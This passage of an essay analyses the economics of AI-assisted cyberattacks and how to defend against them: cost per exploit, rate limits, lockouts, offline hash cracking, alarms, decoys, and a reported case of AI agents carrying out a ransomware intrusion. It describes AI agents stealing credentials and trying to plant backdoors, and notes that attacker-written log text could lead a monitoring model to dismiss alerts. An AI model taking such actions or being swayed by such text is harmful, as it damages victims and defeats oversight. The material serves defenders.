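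*Levels of Friction* argues from human behaviour that people do vastly less of something when there are barriers in the way, even barriers that are easy to overcome. A model doesn't get bored, but a person usually still chooses the target and pays for the attack. Just Security notes that criminals have for years targeted small businesses, local hospitals and schools because these can't afford the best defences. Friction can therefore protect a well-defended company by sending the attacker to an easier target, such as a local hospital.

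Models may weaken this effect too. Palo Alto Networks reports that attackers with AI can try hundreds of targets in parallel and then concentrate on those that show signs of weakness. They still choose targets, but they can do so after testing the defences.

### What one success costs

In ExploitGym, the test on 898 known flaws, GPT-5.5 used an estimated $34.55 of computation per flaw and wrote 120 working exploits with protections off. The whole test therefore cost about $31,000, or $259 per working exploit. Wang and colleagues put the average cost of the successful runs at $22.99, but an attacker also has to pay for the failed ones.

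Carlini and colleagues make the same point about a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. It was one of a thousand runs, which together cost nearly $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

A model that costs less per attempt can cost more per success. GPT-5.4 cost $25.43 per flaw attempted and succeeded 54 times, at $423 per success. GLM-5.1 cost $6.39 per flaw attempted but about $1,435 per success, though the second figure is very rough because it is based on four successes.

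If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is c/p. An attack makes money on average if a success is worth more than c/p. The table shows how the cost changes for GPT-5.5.

| Case | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | $34.55 | 13.4% | $259 |
| Price falls tenfold | $3.46 | 13.4% | $26 |
| Success rate falls tenfold | $34.55 | 1.34% | $2,585 |
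| Both fall tenfold | $3.46 | 1.34% | $259 |

Suppose a thief would earn $1,000 from a success. At the measured cost of about $259 per success, the attack is worthwhile. If a new protection cuts the success rate tenfold, the thief loses about $1,585 on each success. If computation then becomes ten times cheaper, the attack is as profitable as it was before the protection. Without the new protection, the same price drop would cut the cost per success to about $26, making it worthwhile to attack targets worth only $100.

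Standard memory protections cut GPT-5.5's successes from 120 to 21. Wang and colleagues don't give a cost for those runs, but if each cost the usual $34.55, the first pass and the 120 repeat runs would cost about $35,000 in total, or $1,675 for each exploit that still worked. That would deter a thief with $1,000 to gain, but not someone who expects a large ransom.

A real attacker might pay less than these averages suggest. In another 90 tasks, GPT-5.5 got in through a different flaw from the one supplied, and counting those reduces the unprotected cost from $259 to $148. An attacker can also skip unpromising flaws. When Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws, it picked out 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those 40.

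Prices may also fall because smaller models become good enough. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. But reproducing a published finding is easier than discovering it, so this doesn't establish that the smaller models could replace Mythos Preview in an open-ended search.

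An attacker may also have to pay for accounts. Suppose the company bans an account after every failure and a new one costs $20. At a success rate of 1.34%, the attacker fails about 74 times for each success and spends about $1,477 on accounts, even if computation is free. Cheaper models won't reduce this cost unless they also make accounts cheaper to obtain.

### Limits on attempts

Anthropic counts rate limits as friction. That is right for a limit on attempts per hour, which only slows the search, but not for a limit on total attempts, which caps the chance of success, as it did for the six-digit code.

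Every limit counts attempts against something, usually an account or a network address, and attackers can often get more accounts or addresses. With a limit of ten guesses an hour per address, someone who controls 5,000 addresses can make 50,000 guesses an hour. A limit per account prevents this unless the attacker spreads the guesses over many accounts.

The company can also count failed logins across the whole system. That count includes the attacker's failed guesses even when they are spread out, but it doesn't show which logins to refuse, so it is more useful as an alarm than as a limit.

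A login page can make the user wait longer after each wrong password. If the wait starts at one second and doubles each time, an employee who makes three mistakes waits seven seconds in total. After the 20th mistake, the next wait is about six days. This works well if the delay applies to the account, but if it applies to the IP address, an attacker can switch addresses and start again at one second.

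A lockout is stricter because it blocks the account until somebody restores it. It also lets an attacker disrupt work without getting in. If accounts lock after five wrong guesses, someone who knows the user names of 400 employees could lock them all out with 2,000 guesses. The company could instead lock accounts for only 15 minutes, but that turns the total limit back into a rate of 480 guesses a day per account. Permanent lockouts also require a way to restore access, often through a help desk, where the attacker can try to persuade staff to let them in.

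Credentials can limit an attacker's time instead of the number of attempts. Anthropic recommends replacing permanent keys and shared passwords with short-lived tokens that each give access to only a few things. It expects permanent keys in code to be among the first things an attacker using a model finds.

However, software can do a lot before even a short-lived token expires. At the Hugging Face attackers' average pace of one action every 22 seconds, a token valid for 15 minutes would allow about 40 actions. Expiry also does little to stop an attacker who controls a machine that can request new tokens. Anthropic therefore advises companies to tie access to approved hardware as well, so that stolen credentials alone are never enough to get in.

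### Attempts the defender never sees

Limits on the login page apply only to guesses made there. A server normally stores a hash of each password, a value that is easy to calculate from the password but hard to reverse. An attacker who steals the hashes can guess offline, hashing each guess on another machine and looking for a match, without triggering a lockout or alarm.

A password of eight random lower-case letters has about 209 billion possible values. A machine making a billion guesses a second can try them all in three and a half minutes. A deliberately slow hash might limit the same machine to a thousand guesses a second, which raises the time to 6.6 years, but a thousand such machines would need only about two and a half days. Sixteen random letters would take more than a million years even at a billion guesses a second. Slow hashing adds friction that an attacker can overcome with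 more machines, whereas a longer random password makes the search impractical.

Attackers can also look for software flaws out of the defender's sight. Someone with a copy of the file server's program can fail thousands of times on their own computer and then attack the real server once. Keeping the source code secret doesn't prevent this. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview programs without their source code. Working offline, it reconstructed plausible source code and found flaws in it.

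An attacker can't practise this way on things that exist only inside the company, such as its accounts, permissions and network layout. To learn about those, the attacker usually has to act on the company's own machines, where someone may notice.

### Why persistence is noisy

A server that keeps logs records failed logins, requests for forbidden files and connections to closed ports, so a persistent attacker leaves many records. Unit 42, the incident-response team at Palo Alto Networks, lists patterns to look for, including bursts of requests, rapid switching between refused and accepted requests, several logins at once, and accounts that suddenly start using AI services. Each can also happen innocently, so none is strong evidence of an attack on its own.

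Suppose a company has a million sessions a month, ten of which are attacks. Four warning signs each appear independently in 5% of ordinary sessions and 60% of attacks. An alarm based on only one of these signs would flag about 50,000 ordinary sessions. An alarm that requires at least three of the four would flag about 480, or 16 a day, and would still catch nearly half the attacks. In practice there would probably be more false alarms, because the signs aren't independent. For example, the company's own automated programs may produce bursts of requests and parallel logins at the same time.

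The signs of an attack may also be spread across different systems. IT Brief New Zealand describes an industry report in which 87% of incidents involved two or more kinds of system, such as laptops, cloud services and login systems. Somebody has to connect a strange login in one log with a strange download in another while the attack is still under way.

AI-assisted monitoring can help defenders investigate more alerts. Anthropic recommends having a model investigate every alert before a person sees it, whereas people might have time only for the most severe ones. The model can search other logs for related activity and present what it finds. Anthropic suggests starting with one rule that produces many false alarms, giving the model read-only access to the data, and comparing its conclusions with a human reviewer's for two weeks.

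This advice is sensible, although Anthropic sells models that could do the work and gives no figures for how many attacks they catch. A monitoring model is also a model-based filter. Logs contain text that attackers write, such as file names and request contents, and the right wording might lead the model to dismiss an alert. Giving the model read-only access limits the damage, and the company could have a person check a random sample of the dismissed alerts.

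Decoys give a much clearer signal, because employees have no reason to touch them. flyingpenguin's *How SANS Mythos Marketing Disappoints Defenders*, an opinion piece, gives a hypothetical example in which an attacker's AI agent faces ten thousand services and can't tell which one is real. If the agent tries them in random order, and each decoy has a 1% chance of raising an alarm that stops it, the agent has about a 1% chance of reaching the real service before being stopped.

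flyingpenguin's argument also relies on the cost of wasting expensive computation and unknown flaws on decoys. The computation part of that argument will weaken as prices fall, but the decoys will still raise alarms. The bigger doubt is whether the agent really can't tell them apart. Real services have users, history and odd mistakes, and a capable model may notice when these are missing.

### An attack in under ten hours

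An alarm stops an attack only if defenders respond in time. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack in which a person set the objectives and made the important decisions, while AI agents carried out the steps. The attack took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human operators would normally have needed about two weeks.

The agents entered through a company service exposed to the internet and mapped the internal systems. They searched the company's code for passwords and tokens, then used what they found to get into the system that stored its other secrets, where they obtained administrator credentials. The attacker also had the agents write an 80-page report on the company's security weaknesses. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026) points out that the methods weren't especially novel and that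 the main change was speed.

Suppose an alarm had sounded after one hour, and the security team had needed a day to investigate and act. The team would have stepped in with 93% of a two-week attack remaining, but 15 hours after the end of the ten-hour attack. With a one-day response, d in the earlier detection formula is effectively zero throughout a ten-hour attack, however good the alarms are.

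Unit 42 doesn't say when the company noticed the attack or how quickly it responded, so we can't tell from this case how much a faster response would have helped. The two-week figure is also a rough estimate from a team that sells incident response. The attacker claimed during ransom negotiations to have used leading AI models, and Unit 42 found supporting evidence, including structured notes that the agents had passed to each other.

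One control, branch protection, did work in time. It blocks changes to the main copy of a file unless they meet set conditions, such as approval by other people. It stopped the agents when they tried to plant backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud systems. Their speed didn't help, because nobody had to notice the changes for them to be blocked.

The attacker had also set up several separate ways back in, using login keys, cloud accounts and automated programs. Slow containment is especially ineffective against this, because a security team that closes one entrance every 30 minutes will never finish if the agents can open a new one every 10 minutes. Unit 42 therefore recommends prepared procedures that cancel credentials, end sessions and isolate cloud accounts all at once.

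Automatic containment has the same weakness as lockouts, because a false alarm could shut down the business, and an attacker could trigger one deliberately. Anthropic wants people to decide whether to contain an attack and models to collect the evidence. The two recommendations are compatible if a person makes the decision and software carries it out. That person has to be available at any hour, so Anthropic also advises companies to settle in advance who can authorise taking a service offline and how fast.

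### What if attempts were free and unlimited?

The attacker in Unit 42's case used stolen keys to run AI models on the victim's cloud account, so the victim paid for some of the computation. Defenders should therefore ask whether each control would still hold if attempts were free and unlimited, and if not, what limits or reveals the attempts. The table applies this test to the file server.

| Control | Holds against free, unlimited attempts? | What caps or reveals the attempts? |
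|---|---|---|
| Permission check that covers every route to the salary file | Yes, while its assumptions hold | It doesn't depend on a cap or an alarm |
| Passkey login with no weaker alternative | Yes, while its assumptions hold | It doesn't depend on a cap or an alarm |
| Password login | No | A total limit per account, and an alarm that counts failures across all accounts |
| Administration service on an unusual port | No | An alarm for port scans, though closing the port is better |
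| AI filter on the chat assistant | No | Account bans and review of suspicious conversations |
| Short password whose hash has been stolen | No | Nothing, so the company must replace the password |

A cap should count something the attacker can't easily get more of, so network addresses alone aren't enough. An alarm should lead to action before the attacker can finish, and the company can test this by staging an attack and timing the response. Anthropic suggests practising for five incidents in the same week, because a team that copes with one may fall behind when several arrive together.

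If nothing caps the number of attempts or detects them, the company should plan as if the attacker will get past the control, and restrict what they can reach next. For example, Anthropic advises making sure that someone who takes over an employee's laptop can't reach the systems that build the company's software.
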